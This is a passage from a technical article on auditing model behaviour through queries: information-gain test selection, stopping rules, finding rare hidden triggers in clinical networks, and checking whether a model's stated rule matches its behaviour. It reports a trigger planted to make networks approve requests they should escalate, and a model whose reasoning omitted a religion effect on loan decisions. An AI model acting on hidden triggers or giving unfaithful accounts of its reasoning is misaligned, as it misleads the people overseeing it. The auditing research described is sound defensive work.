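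Speed is rarely the main problem in a single audit, and a trained proposer gives no estimate of how informative its message will be. The tester can still use a trained proposer and get that estimate by asking it for several messages and ranking them by expected information gain (EIG).

### Do models only look for confirmation?

People trying to find a rule often choose tests that should succeed if their guess is right. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and tries 8-10-12, then 20-22-24, will be told that both fit and won't learn that the guess is too narrow. Only six people got the rule right the first time they announced one. Before that, they had averaged 1.79 tests that should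 fail under their current guess for every test that should succeed, compared with 0.24 for the others.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with language models. Each game starts with a triple that fits four rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". In each of 45 rounds, the model states its current guess at the hidden rule, proposes a triple and learns whether that triple fits the rule. The researchers ran 80 games with each of eleven models. That count includes three Qwen models twice, once with reasoning before each reply and once without.

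All eleven models favoured confirming tests, with between 0.14 and 0.72 disconfirming tests for each confirming one. They found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and models that used a higher proportion of disconfirming tests tended to do better.

The researchers then tried two prompts that psychologists had developed for people. The first tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a triple that is opposite in that respect. The second asks for two rules at once, one for triples that fit and one for those that don't. With these prompts, the average success rate rose from 42% to 56%. Those averages match the results for the six models that reasoned before answering. For the five that answered immediately, the averages work out at 19% without the prompts, 25% with the first and 13% with the second.

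Fine-tuning made part of the improvement permanent. Jhaveri and colleagues trained two Qwen models on tests the same models had produced under the opposite-feature prompt, but left that prompt out of the training examples. The trained models did better at both the number game and a new game, in which the player has to work out which objects switch on a machine. At the new game, they did not do as well as the original models did when given the prompt for that game.

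The researchers also told the models when their answers to competition maths problems were wrong and let them try again up to five times. After fine-tuning, the smaller model's final success rate rose from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another. The larger model's gains were too small to rule out chance. Retrying a maths problem is only loosely similar to testing a rule, so the smaller model's improvement could reflect a general willingness to try a different approach.

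In a standard reply to Wason, which Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge, the psychologists Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha pointed out in 1987 that a confirming test can refute a guess if the true rule is narrower. Suppose the tester believes rule A (escalate hazards), but the model follows rule C (escalate hazards that involve a child). Only messages that report a hazard but mention no child expose the mistake. Rule A predicts "escalate" for all of them, so they are confirming tests, and no disconfirming test would reveal the problem. If the model instead follows rule D (hazard or child), only disconfirming tests can expose the mistake, and they must mention a child but no hazard.

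In the complaint example, neither type of test has an advantage at the start. The three useful messages that rule A would escalate have EIGs of 0.36, 0.46 and 0.53 bits, and the three that it would not escalate have the same values. Wason's task favours disconfirming tests because the true rule is much broader than the rules people tend to guess. Jhaveri and colleagues kept the ratio as their measure because their hidden rules are also generally broad, although some, such as "all cube numbers", are narrow.

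The ratio doesn't explain all of their results. When the largest Qwen model reasoned before replying, its success rate rose from 33% to 41% while its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14. The opposite-feature prompt may also help because it makes the model vary one feature at a time. A tester who calculates EIG doesn't need to choose between confirming and disconfirming tests, but one who relies on a prompt should ask for both.

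### How informative are the queries that models choose?

*Failing to Falsify* counts types of test, whereas *Playing ZendoWorld* measures their expected information gain (EIG). The players received written descriptions of the scenes so that errors in visual perception would not affect the comparison. The program with the full grammar chose scenes to tell apart the rules it still considered possible, and its scenes had the highest EIG. The same program had the second-highest EIG when it chose scenes at random.

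Two players that relied on GPT-5 mini did much worse. One prompted the model for scenes. The other, adapted from LLM-SMC-S, kept a pool of rules and chose the best of ten suggested scenes. For both, the EIG was close to zero after about ten examples. The researchers suggest that these players were relying on rules that the evidence had already refuted, or were proposing scenes too similar to earlier ones. Piriyakulkij, Langenfeld and colleagues reported a consistent result in 2024, when they found that proposed experiments did not consistently beat random ones.

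The game's design may be partly to blame, because players can announce a rule only after correctly predicting whether their own scene obeys it, which rewards scenes with predictable answers. In the version with images, the player with the pool of rules predicted 75.2% of the answers correctly but won only 13.6% of its games. People who played a subset of the games predicted 53.9% correctly and won 73.3%. A player whose scenes always split the remaining rules evenly would predict about half of the answers correctly, so the human figure is compatible with well-chosen scenes, though bad predictions would produce it too.

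Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Advanced Reasoning of Large Language Models via Black-Box Environment Interaction*, examined whether models adapt their queries to the answers they receive. Their benchmark, ORACLE, has 96 hidden functions, including circuits, ciphers and mechanical systems, and they ran 19 models on it. In one comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and o4-mini each had ten queries to investigate circuits and ciphers, and received the answers either after each query or all at the end. Accuracy was about the same both ways, which suggests that the models made little use of earlier answers when choosing later queries.

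The examples that Yin and colleagues print support their interpretation, though equal accuracy could also mean that the order of queries hardly matters for these problems. With an eight-input circuit, o4-mini began with every input off, then switched on mostly one input at a time, in order. It tried only one pair of inputs and got every question in the final test wrong. Testing features one at a time is a reasonable way to begin, but it can't reveal a rule that needs two together. For example, an auditor who sent only messages with a hazard or a child, never both, would never see rule C escalate anything.

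These models date from 2025. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The model is given a series of cases in fields such as finance and healthcare, and for each one it has to choose the best of four actions, which a hidden rule determines. Before each batch of cases, it can try out as many cases of its own design as it likes. Partway through, the rule changes without warning. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol scored 61.9.

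Requiring the models to test more cases raised the average number of different cases they tried from 33.9 to 53.8, but the average score fell by 2.0 points. Letting them keep the completed cases and results in view raised the average score by 9.4 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that choosing informative cases is probably the main remaining bottleneck, though they did not measure how informative the cases were. The completed cases may also have helped because they resembled the ones that counted towards the score.

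The tester should therefore reserve a larger share of queries for random inputs while the candidate rules are still predicting answers badly. The tester can create a random input by picking a combination of features at random and having the proposer write a message to match. Adding a few of these messages to the proposer's list before ranking it is another precaution that takes little effort.

### Faults in generated inputs

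A proposer may also write something different from what the tester asked for, most often an edit that changes two features at once. In the number game, a player who wants to test "all odd" might change −9, 55, −71 to −8, 55, −71. That also removes the only multiple of 3, so a "no" would fit both "all odd" and "at least one multiple of 3". Changing −9 to −6 instead would introduce an even number while keeping a multiple of 3.

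With text, it's harder to change only one feature. Suppose the tester has sent the short message with a hazard and no child, which the model did not escalate, and now asks the proposer to add a child. A short message with both features would have an EIG of 0.49 bits. But the proposer may add two sentences about a three-year-old standing next to the heater, making the message long. Rules A to E all predict "escalate" for a long message with a hazard and a child, so the EIG drops to zero. If the tester still scores the message as short and the model escalates it, rule E will lose probability even though it correctly predicted the result.

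The tester should therefore check the features of the finished message before calculating its EIG. Code can count the words, and a separate language model that has not seen the original request can judge whether the message reports a hazard or mentions a child. A message that fails the check may still be useful if the tester scores it using the features it actually has. But features that nobody listed, such as tone or spelling, can change unnoticed. Writing several versions of each message from different starting points makes it less likely that they all share the same accidental change.

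Unnatural inputs are a second problem. A proposer asked for a short message that mentions a child but no hazard might produce "There is a child. I want a refund." The audited model may respond to the odd wording instead of the mention of a child, and the company will never receive such a message. Starting from a real complaint and changing as little as possible usually works better. The tester can also mix generated messages with real ones, ask someone to pick out the fakes, and rewrite those that are easy to spot.

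But a filter that keeps only typical messages would go too far. It would remove the most informative ones, because any message that separates the rules will be unlike those in the company's files. The combination of features can be rare as long as the wording is ordinary.

Finally, a rule may have no clear prediction for an input. One rule Jhaveri and colleagues use is "each number divides the next". Whether 0-0-0 fits it depends on whether zero divides zero, and their code counts it as a "no". The same problem arises in an audit if a candidate rule is "escalate if the message mentions a child under five" and a message mentions a child without giving their age.

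When a rule leaves a case undefined, treating its prediction as "do not escalate" can unfairly penalise it. At a 10% error rate, if the model escalates the message, the odds shift by a factor of 9 towards any rival that predicted escalation. If the tester gives both outputs a probability of 0.5 under the unclear rule, the factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Using 0.5 is the safer default when the message is still worth sending to tell the other rules apart. If the unclear rule is a leading candidate, the tester should state the child's age in the message, or split the rule into two versions that each make a definite prediction.

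## When to stop, and what query-only audits find and miss

A tester with a steady supply of useful test inputs could keep querying indefinitely, so they need a rule for stopping. They can stop when one candidate is probable enough, when no remaining query is worth running, or when a fixed budget runs out.

### Stopping rules

Suppose the tester in the complaint example decides to stop once a rule reaches a probability of 0.95. They assume a 10% error rate, always send a message with the highest expected information gain (EIG), and get these answers:

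| Message | Model's answer | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only, short | do not escalate | 0.080 | 0.360 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.360 |
| Hazard, no child, long | do not escalate | 0.015 | 0.609 | 0.305 | 0.004 | 0.068 |
| Child only, short | escalate | 0.003 | 0.929 | 0.052 | 0.006 | 0.011 |
| Child only, short (new wording) | escalate | 0.000 | 0.986 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

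The tester stops after four queries, when the probability of rule B ("escalate if the message mentions a child") is 0.986. If the right rule is on the list and the priors and error rate are accurate, a tester who stops once a rule's probability reaches 0.95 will be wrong at most 5% of the time, however many queries they needed. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (2014) covers a similar problem, choosing among several hypotheses by experiments with known costs and known probabilities for each result. A threshold rule is asymptotically optimal there, meaning that as the permitted error shrinks towards zero, no other rule can stay within it at a noticeably lower cost.

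The tester can also stop when the best remaining query would reveal too little to justify running it. After the fourth answer, the best query would add only 0.02 bits of information, compared with 0.53 for the first query.

However, a tester who evaluates each query on its own may stop too early. Suppose two rules are equally probable, a query costs $50, and picking the wrong rule would cost $1,000. The first answer raises the probability of one rule to 0.9, so stopping there means an expected loss of $100. A second answer would either raise that probability to 0.988 or make the two rules equally probable again. Neither result would lead the tester to prefer the other rule, so the second query alone would add $50 in cost and leave the expected loss at $100. But if the tester plans to send a third query whenever the second answer contradicts the first, the expected loss falls to $28 and the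 expected cost of the extra queries is $59. The total is $87, $13 less than the expected loss from stopping after the first answer.

Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, prove that for any given way of choosing queries, it is best to stop exactly when stopping now is worth at least as much as the expected value of continuing, including the option to stop later. A fixed threshold ignores the value of continuing. In their illustration, experiments stop when the score, information gained minus costs, crosses 1.8. One series of experiments crosses the threshold immediately and misses higher scores later, while another never crosses it and continues past its best point. Cheng and Huan train a program to choose experiments and stopping points together. They force it to continue at first, because otherwise it can get stuck stopping early.

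A fixed query budget is the easiest stopping rule to apply, and it makes audits of different models comparable. But the budget may run out before the evidence favours any candidate. In that case, the tester should report the surviving candidates with their probabilities instead of choosing one. The tester should also reserve part of the budget for checking the final candidate, because even a posterior of 0.986 can be badly wrong.

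### Why a high posterior can mislead

Suppose the model actually escalates any message that mentions a vulnerable person, including children, frail parents and pregnant women. None of the four test messages mentioned a vulnerable adult, so this rule predicts all four answers, just as rule B does. But a posterior only compares the rules on the list, and this one isn't there, so rule B gets the probability this rule would have had.

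With more queries, even a rule that fits badly can become almost certain. Suppose the best rule on a list predicts 40 out of 50 answers and the next best predicts 35. Assuming a 10% error rate, the five extra correct predictions multiply the odds by 9^5, or about 59,000, although the best rule is wrong one time in five. The catch-all candidate wouldn't reveal the poor fit either if it gave each answer a probability of 0.5, because the data would favour the best rule over it by about 1,700 to 1.

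The tester can catch this by counting errors. A rule with a 10% error rate should be wrong about five times in 50 messages, and the chance of ten or more errors is about 2.5%. The count is less useful when the tester chose all the messages to separate the listed rules, as the vulnerable-adult example shows.

Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse how a missing rule and a skewed choice of inputs combine. Let *f*\* be the model's true behaviour, *g* the closest candidate to it, and *h* the candidate that the tester ends up with. The squared error of *h* is

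(*h* − *f*\*)² = (*g* − *f*\*)² + (*h* − *g*)² + 2(*g* − *f*\*)(*h* − *g*),

averaged over the inputs the model will meet in use. The first term is the price of the missing rule, and no choice of queries can reduce it. The second comes from not finding the best candidate. The third can have either sign. Suppose the model escalates some kind of message with probability 0.9, and the best candidate says 0.7. If the tester ends up with a candidate that says 0.6, the three terms are 0.04, 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.09. With a candidate that says 0.8, the third term is −0.04 and the total is only 0.01.

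Tang and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error, which grows with the largest ratio of an input's frequency in use to its frequency among the queries. If messages about vulnerable adults make up 20% of the company's mail but 2% of the queries, that ratio is at least 10. Choosing queries by EIG does nothing to keep this ratio low. Tang and colleagues add terms to their selection score that favour representative inputs and inputs likely to make the third term negative. In their experiments, this worked better than seeking informative inputs, representative inputs, or both.

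*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) finds that misspecification predicts when adaptively chosen data will bias the conclusions, and that models that assume more variation in the observations are less prone to this bias. This is another reason to assume a 10% error rate instead of 1% when in doubt.

The most direct check is a batch of new complaints, drawn at random from the company's mail and kept apart from the adaptive queries. If 5% of complaints mention a vulnerable adult but no child, 60 random complaints have a 95% chance of including at least one. Rule B will make the wrong prediction for that complaint, and the tester will know to write more rules. The tester then needs another batch to check the revised rule, because the first one helped to produce it.

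### Estimating how often the final rule is wrong

Suppose the final rule correctly predicts the model's answers to all *n* random complaints. If the rule were wrong about a share ε of the mail, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − ε)^*n*. The tester can find the largest error rate compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, by solving

(1 − ε)^*n* = 0.05.

For small ε, ln(1 − ε) is close to −ε, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so ε is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Sixty clean results show that the inferred rule is wrong about at most 5% of the mail, and 300 show that it is wrong about at most 1%. One wrong prediction raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

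The limit holds only if the tester fixes the number of complaints in advance and has not used them to choose the rule. It doesn't hold for someone who draws batch after batch and reports the first clean one. It also applies only to the mail the tester sampled from, so it could fail next year if the company starts selling a different product.

Accuracy on the adaptively chosen messages can't replace this check. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) explains that active selection favours inputs that are hard to predict, which makes the error look too high. Suppose 90% of the company's mail is typical, and the final rule is always right about it. The other 10% is unusual, such as long messages about a hazard with no child, and the rule is wrong about a fifth of those. The rule's true error rate is 2%, but a tester who sent only unusual messages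 would measure 20%. Active selection can also make the error look too low. When all the listed rules share a mistake, EIG steers the tester away from the messages that would reveal it.

If the tester knows how likely each message was to be selected, they can correct the estimate by weighting. Suppose they draw 50 typical and 50 unusual messages at random, and the rule is wrong about ten of the unusual ones and none of the typical ones. The raw error rate is 10%. Unusual messages make up 10% of the mail but 50% of the sample, so each gets a weight of 0.2. The corrected rate is 10 × 0.2/100 = 2%. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) provides two unbiased weighted estimators for inputs selected one after another from a fixed pool. The second varies less from sample to sample. Weighting only works if every message has some chance of selection, so it can't correct the estimate if the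 tester always sends the highest-scoring message.

Active testing uses the same idea to measure a model's accuracy with fewer labelled examples. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) guide the selection with a second model, which can be smaller than the model under test and doesn't need updating as results come in. They found they could choose examples well without first running the model under test, which is convenient for an audit because queries to that model are often the main expense.

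*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) extends active testing to models that generate free text. Neyman allocation is a survey method that samples each group in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. If the tester expects error rates of 20% for unusual messages, which make up 10% of the mail, and 1% for typical ones, the method takes about 31% of the sample from the unusual messages.

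### The cost of finding rare behaviour

Suppose the model behaves differently whenever some trigger is present, and the trigger occurs in a share *p* of inputs. One random query misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, the tester needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*),

which is about 3/*p*.

| Share of inputs with the trigger | Random queries for a 95% chance of a hit | Chance of a hit in 150 queries |
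|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 299 | 78% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 14% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1.5% |

This is the rule of three in reverse. A company is unlikely to find a trigger such as the made-up word "zyrpluk" with random complaints, however many it can afford to test.

A hit is also easy to overlook. If the model deviates at random on one answer in ten, 3,000 queries will produce about 300 unexpected answers, and a trigger with *p* = 0.001 will account for only about three of them. Sending each of those 300 messages four more times would take about 1,200 extra queries and would separate most of the random errors from the ones that recur.

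A good guess about the trigger helps far more than a larger sample. Suppose the trigger occurs in one in a thousand complaints overall but in one in ten complaints about recalled products. A tester who samples only complaints about recalled products needs 29 queries instead of 2,995 for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once. The tester can't get this guess from EIG, because a trigger that appears in none of the candidate rules doesn't affect the score.

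### Earlier programs that chose their own queries

Programs that query a model and stop automatically once they have enough evidence are older than today's language models. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) explains one prediction at a time. An anchor is a set of conditions that the original input meets and that nearly guarantees the prediction, whatever the rest of the input contains. At least 95% of altered inputs that meet the conditions must get the same prediction. For example, if a film review contains "not" and "bad", the model almost always classifies it as positive.

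The program starts with a rule that has no conditions and tries adding each available one. To compare the resulting rules without wasting queries, it repeatedly tests the rule with the best record so far and the other rule that could most plausibly be better. It stops comparing when the confidence intervals for these two rules overlap by no more than a set tolerance. It then tests the selected rule until it is confident that the rule's precision is above or below 95%. A fuller version keeps ten rules at each stage and returns the anchor that covers the most inputs.

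On nine combinations of dataset and model, anchors predicted other cases with a precision of 93% to 100%. LIME, an earlier method that approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum of features, reached 66% to 81% when its explanations were applied to every case. But an average anchor covered only 1% to 29% of cases. Near a decision boundary, an anchor may need so many conditions that it describes little more than the original input. An anchor also doesn't identify the full rule. Under both rule A and rule D, "reports a hazard" is an anchor for any message with a hazard, so finding it wouldn't help the tester choose between them.

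Lu and Ester's program, Active Decision Set Induction (*An Active Approach for Model Interpretation*, 2019), tries to describe the whole model with a set of if-then rules that predicts "yes" when any rule applies. It scores a set by how often it agrees with the model, minus 0.01 for each rule, so an extra rule must improve agreement by at least one percentage point. In each round, the program picks the two most promising ways to add, remove or change a rule and compares them with new queries until their confidence intervals no longer overlap. It creates these queries by editing existing cases to satisfy the rule being tested. The search ends after a fixed number of rounds.

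Lu and Ester tried the program on a neural network that predicts income from census data. It produced 29 rules that agreed with the network on 88.4% of test cases without any new queries, and 24 rules with 89.7% agreement when it could choose queries. A version that couldn't choose queries but was given the same number of artificial cases at the start reached 89.5% with 28 rules. Most of the gain in agreement therefore came from having more data, and choosing the queries mainly made the list shorter. Lu and Ester acknowledge that the search biases the program's own estimate of agreement, so the results on separate test cases are more trustworthy.

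Later explainers report how uncertain they are and use that uncertainty to pick queries. BayesLIME, from 2021, puts a probability distribution on each feature's weight and queries altered inputs whose outputs it finds hard to predict. UnRAvEL, from 2022, balances exploring new inputs against staying near the original. Chugh, Prasad and Shah (2026), in *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations*, use EIG directly in a method called EAGLE. For a weighted sum of features, they show that the input *z* with the highest EIG is the one that maximises

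π(*z*) × *z*ᵀ*Vz*,

where π(*z*) measures how close *z* is to the original input and *V* describes the remaining uncertainty about the weights. The best query is therefore a nearby input that combines features whose weights are still uncertain.

Chugh and colleagues also prove that returns diminish. With *d* features, the total information from *t* queries, in their measure, is at most 2*d* ln(1 + *t*/*d*). For ten features, the limit is 48 after 100 queries and 79 after 500, so five times as many queries raise it by less than two thirds. On six datasets, EAGLE needed 310 to 390 queries to reduce uncertainty as much as BayesLIME did with 500. EAGLE's list of the top five features was also the most consistent between runs on four of the six datasets.

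The saving depends on the assumption that a weighted sum fits the model. Neither π(*z*) nor *V* depends on the model's answers, so even if the weighted sum fitted badly, EAGLE would choose inputs by the same criterion and this measure of uncertainty would shrink just as fast. A tester would still need fresh inputs near the original to check the fit.

### An audit of 32 clinical models

Language models can now run this kind of audit from start to finish. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial. They used four types of model, from logistic regression to neural networks, to predict two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months. They then made three copies of each model and planted one flaw in each copy:

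- a group of patients whose risk the model underestimates, such as women with a particular visual defect;
- a known risk factor with its effect reversed, so that, for example, drowsiness lowers the predicted risk;
- a sudden step in risk at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment.

This gave 24 flawed models and eight clean ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times without knowing which were flawed. It could write code and get the model's predictions for any patients it invented, but it couldn't see the model's internals. Its task was to write a formula that imitates the model and to list the model's problems. Liu and Yang set the rules for judging the replies before the first run, and a program applied them.

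Astra's formulas matched the models' outputs closely, with an average R² of 0.976, where 1 would be a perfect match. An analyst's formula averaged 0.959. Astra's formulas matched more closely but were longer, with a median of 128 terms compared with 42 for the analyst's. R² also averages over all patients, so a formula could miss a behaviour that affects one patient in a thousand and still score almost as well.

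Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99%. The flaw it missed was the smallest reversal, in the effect of a visuospatial disorder on the risk of death. A script that Liu and Yang wrote for the purpose found all 24 flaws. The comparison favours the script, because its authors knew the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of established risk factors. Astra had no such list, although its prompt named the three kinds of problem to report.

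Astra also reported many problems that nobody had planted. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the audited models, and 60% failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10%. To pass, a reported subgroup or step had to shift the model's average predictions by at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale, where a planted subgroup or step was worth 1.0. A reported reversal had to hold on average. Liu and Yang later sorted the failures:

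| Result | Reports |
|---|---|
| Passed | 434 |
| Failed: real on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| Failed: true for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 |

Only the last group, 15% of the checkable reports, may be invented, and some of those may be true for one unusual kind of patient. This sorting is less reliable than the original check because Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results. A hospital would still have a lot of reports to sort. The planted flaw was at the top of the list in 68 of the 69 runs that found it, but 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also listed at least one problem, so a reader who always trusted the first item would have rejected most of the clean models.

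Liu and Yang also tested whether surprising patterns in the clean models held for patients who joined the trial later. Of the 601 patterns Astra listed, 11% held, compared with 6% of random pairs of features. After the researchers discarded patterns that failed a check on the training data, 33% of Astra's held, about the same as the 30% from a standard statistical scan. A pattern can describe a model accurately and still not hold for new patients, because the model has learned noise too.

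The conditions were much easier than in the complaint example. The models gave exact numerical predictions with no random variation. Astra typically ran code about a dozen times, and each time it could request predictions for many patients. All the inputs had names, so even the flaw that affected only 1% of patients, which reversed the effect of being unconscious, was easy to test by changing one input.

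*Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), an earlier study with simulated networks, found that seeing a network's internals made no measurable difference when Astra could run code. Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs on networks that had one, including 12 runs that used only queries. In six of six runs, it also found a group of patients whose deaths were under-recorded in the training data.

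### A trigger that queries mostly missed

Rare behaviour is harder to find, as Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) show in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. They trained small networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans. Four written rules determine which requests a network must escalate to a specialist. Some networks had failed to learn one rule, which had applied only together with another during training, much as hazards and children coincide in the company's files. Others had a shifted threshold or a hidden trigger. When the volume of the treatment target was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres, the trigger made a network approve requests that it should have escalated.

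Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the written rules and could send up to 150 requests in three batches, but could not run code. It found the unlearned rule in all four networks it tested for that flaw, found the shifted threshold in the one network it tested for that, and correctly cleared a healthy network. It found the trigger in only one of three networks, and counting that one as a success is generous. The range of volumes it reported was 4.5 times too wide, and it met the researchers' criterion only because they had added many requests from the trigger range to the test set.

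The 150 queries were too few because random requests would rarely set off the trigger. It required a request with a missing structure, which a fifth of the randomly generated requests had, and a volume within a range that covers 4 of the 320 possible cubic centimetres. At most 0.25% of random requests could therefore set it off, and 150 random requests would have had at most a 31% chance of including one that did.

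The networks with triggers also made scattered mistakes outside the trigger range, on 354 to 473 of 399,528 test requests, or about 0.1%. A healthy network made at most three. With 3,000 random requests, a tester would have had at least a 93% chance of finding one of these mistakes, compared with 12% to 16% with 150. Nusrat and Nusrat ran the full test on all 21 networks in 0.4 seconds. When queries are this fast and code can apply the stated rule, a very large random sample is a better safeguard than carefully selecting test inputs.

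Liu and Yang compare this study with their earlier one and conclude that the budget for queries and computation matters more than access to a network's internals. That is plausible, but the two studies also used different language models, tasks and criteria.

Clearing a healthy model may be the hardest part of an audit. Opus 5.5 also tried to audit the networks without queries, by reading their internal numbers. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks but cleared only two of five healthy ones without being pressed for an answer. When the budget ran out and the researchers demanded a verdict, its answers were either wrong or labelled as tentative. An audit that ends this way should count as undecided, whatever verdict the auditor gives.

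## Testing whether the rule a model states is the rule it follows

A company that already has the model's explanation can start from the stated rule instead of finding one from scratch. It can then compare that rule with others that could explain the model's outputs, using the same steps as in any other audit.

### Comparing the stated rule with its best rival

The tester rewrites the model's explanation as a precise rule and sends the model messages for which that rule and the leading alternatives predict different responses. The tester then reports the odds of the stated rule against the alternative that best predicted the responses.

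In the four-query audit of the complaint example, rule B predicted every answer and rule A, the stated rule, predicted none. At a 10% error rate, the answers favour B by 9^4 = 6,561 to 1. The tester had given A twice the prior of B, so the final odds are about 3,280 to 1. Reporting both figures is useful because it lets readers substitute their own priors. Someone who started 99% sure of A, and divided the other 1% among the rivals in the original proportions, would still end with odds of 22 to 1 in favour of B.

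Choosing the best rival after seeing the answers gives the rivals an unfair advantage, since one rival in a long list may fit by luck. The advantage is limited, however. If the model follows rule A with the assumed error rate, the average ratio between the likelihoods of B and A is

Σ P(*D* | A) × P(*D* | B)/P(*D* | A) = Σ P(*D* | B) = 1.

A ratio that is never negative and averages 1 has at most a 1/*K* chance of reaching *K*. With *m* rivals, the chance that at least one of their ratios reaches *K* is at most *m*/*K*. For four rivals and a ratio of 6,561, that is 0.06%. With 100 rivals, a tester who wants this chance to be at most 1% needs a ratio of 10,000, which takes a lead of five correct predictions. With one rival, a lead of three is enough. The limit applies only to rivals listed before the queries, so testing a rival added later requires new queries.

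Comparing whole rules makes most sense if models follow one rule or another instead of a blend. Some small networks do. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examines 79 networks trained to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. The training examples fitted two rules. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the main clause's auxiliary. The rules disagree on a sentence such as "the dog that can swim has eaten", where the first auxiliary is "can" but the main clause's is "has". All 79 were perfect on sentences like those in training, but on sentences that separated the rules they split into two clusters, one for each rule.

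No published study seems to have chosen its tests of faithfulness by expected information gain. The closest is *Biases in the Blind Spot*, which tests each concept on a small batch of edited inputs, doubles the batch at each stage, and stops when the effect is clear or has almost no chance of becoming clear. This saves about a third of the queries. But its method only determines how long to test each concept, not which input would best separate two rules.

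### Vague, partial and shifting explanations

Suppose the model says only that it escalated a message "for safety reasons". Before sending any queries, the tester can write down several precise readings of this explanation, such as rules A (a hazard), C (a hazard and a child) and D (a hazard or a child). If the readings are equally probable, the likelihood of the explanation is the average of their likelihoods. When the model does not escalate the short message with a hazard and no child, rules A, C and D give that answer probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.37. The answer favours rule B over the explanation by only 2.5 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 over rule A alone.

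A vague explanation also gains less support when its prediction is correct. If the model had escalated the message, the odds would have moved towards the explanation by a factor of 6.3 instead of 9. The tester should fix the readings before seeing the answers, because someone who chooses a reading afterwards can make almost any explanation fit them. If nobody can derive a prediction from an explanation, as with "I weighed all the relevant factors", the tester should report it as untestable.

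A partial explanation names a real factor and leaves out others. "I escalated this because it reports a hazard" could mean that only hazards matter, which is rule A, or it could make the weaker claim that the hazard made a difference. To check the weaker claim, the tester removes the hazard from some messages and changes nothing else. If the model follows rule C, the weaker claim is true and the stronger one is false, so the report should give a result for each. The test messages need to vary because, if the model follows rule D, removing the hazard from a message that also mentions a child doesn't change the output, even though hazards matter in other messages.

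Some omitted factors have small effects. *Biases in the Blind Spot* includes a test in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 decided on loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, over 2,500 applications, and mentioned religion in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. A rule based on finances might still predict most of the decisions. Such an explanation would be incomplete but still useful, and the tester should report the size of the omitted effect along with the odds.

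A model may also give a different explanation for each input. In one pair of applications from the same test, the finances were identical, yet the model's reasoning treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable concern in one case and as outweighed by creditworthiness in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable alone, but no rule based only on finances can give two outputs for the same finances. The tester can repeat both queries to check whether the model's answers vary at random. If they don't, something other than the finances made the difference.

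If the explanations don't contradict one another, the tester can treat each as a rule for inputs similar to the one it was given for. They then test each rule on edited versions of that input and report how many rules correctly predict the model's outputs.

### Stating a rule after using it

In the most direct test, researchers choose a rule, check that the model's answers follow it, and ask the model to state it. Sherburn and colleagues did this with ArticulateRules, a set of tasks based on 29 kinds of rule about strings of five words. To separate each rule from its near variants, they altered the strings in 15 ways, such as replacing "cat" with the Spanish "gato" or splitting "frog" into "fro g". A string containing "DOG" is needed to tell whether the rule "contains the word 'dog'" is case-sensitive.

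The researchers showed each model 64 labelled strings and asked it to label another. For the three kinds of rule that each model applied best, they then asked it to identify the rule, either by choosing between two descriptions or by stating it in its own words.

| Model | Labels ordinary strings correctly | Labels altered strings correctly | Picks the right description of two | States the rule in its own words |
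|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100% | 93% | 100% | 72% |
| GPT-3 | 99% | 90% | 45% | 7% |
| Curie (a smaller GPT-3) | 94% | 76% | 44% | 1% |

GPT-3 labelled strings almost as well as GPT-4 but did no better than guessing at recognising the rule. The researchers then trained it further until it labelled more than 90% of both ordinary and altered strings correctly for ten kinds of rule, but it still stated the rule correctly in none of 200 cases. They also trained it on correct explanations for nine of the kinds and tested it on the tenth, leaving out each kind in turn. This helped very little. Its accuracy at stating the rule stayed at zero for seven of the ten kinds and exceeded 15% for only one.

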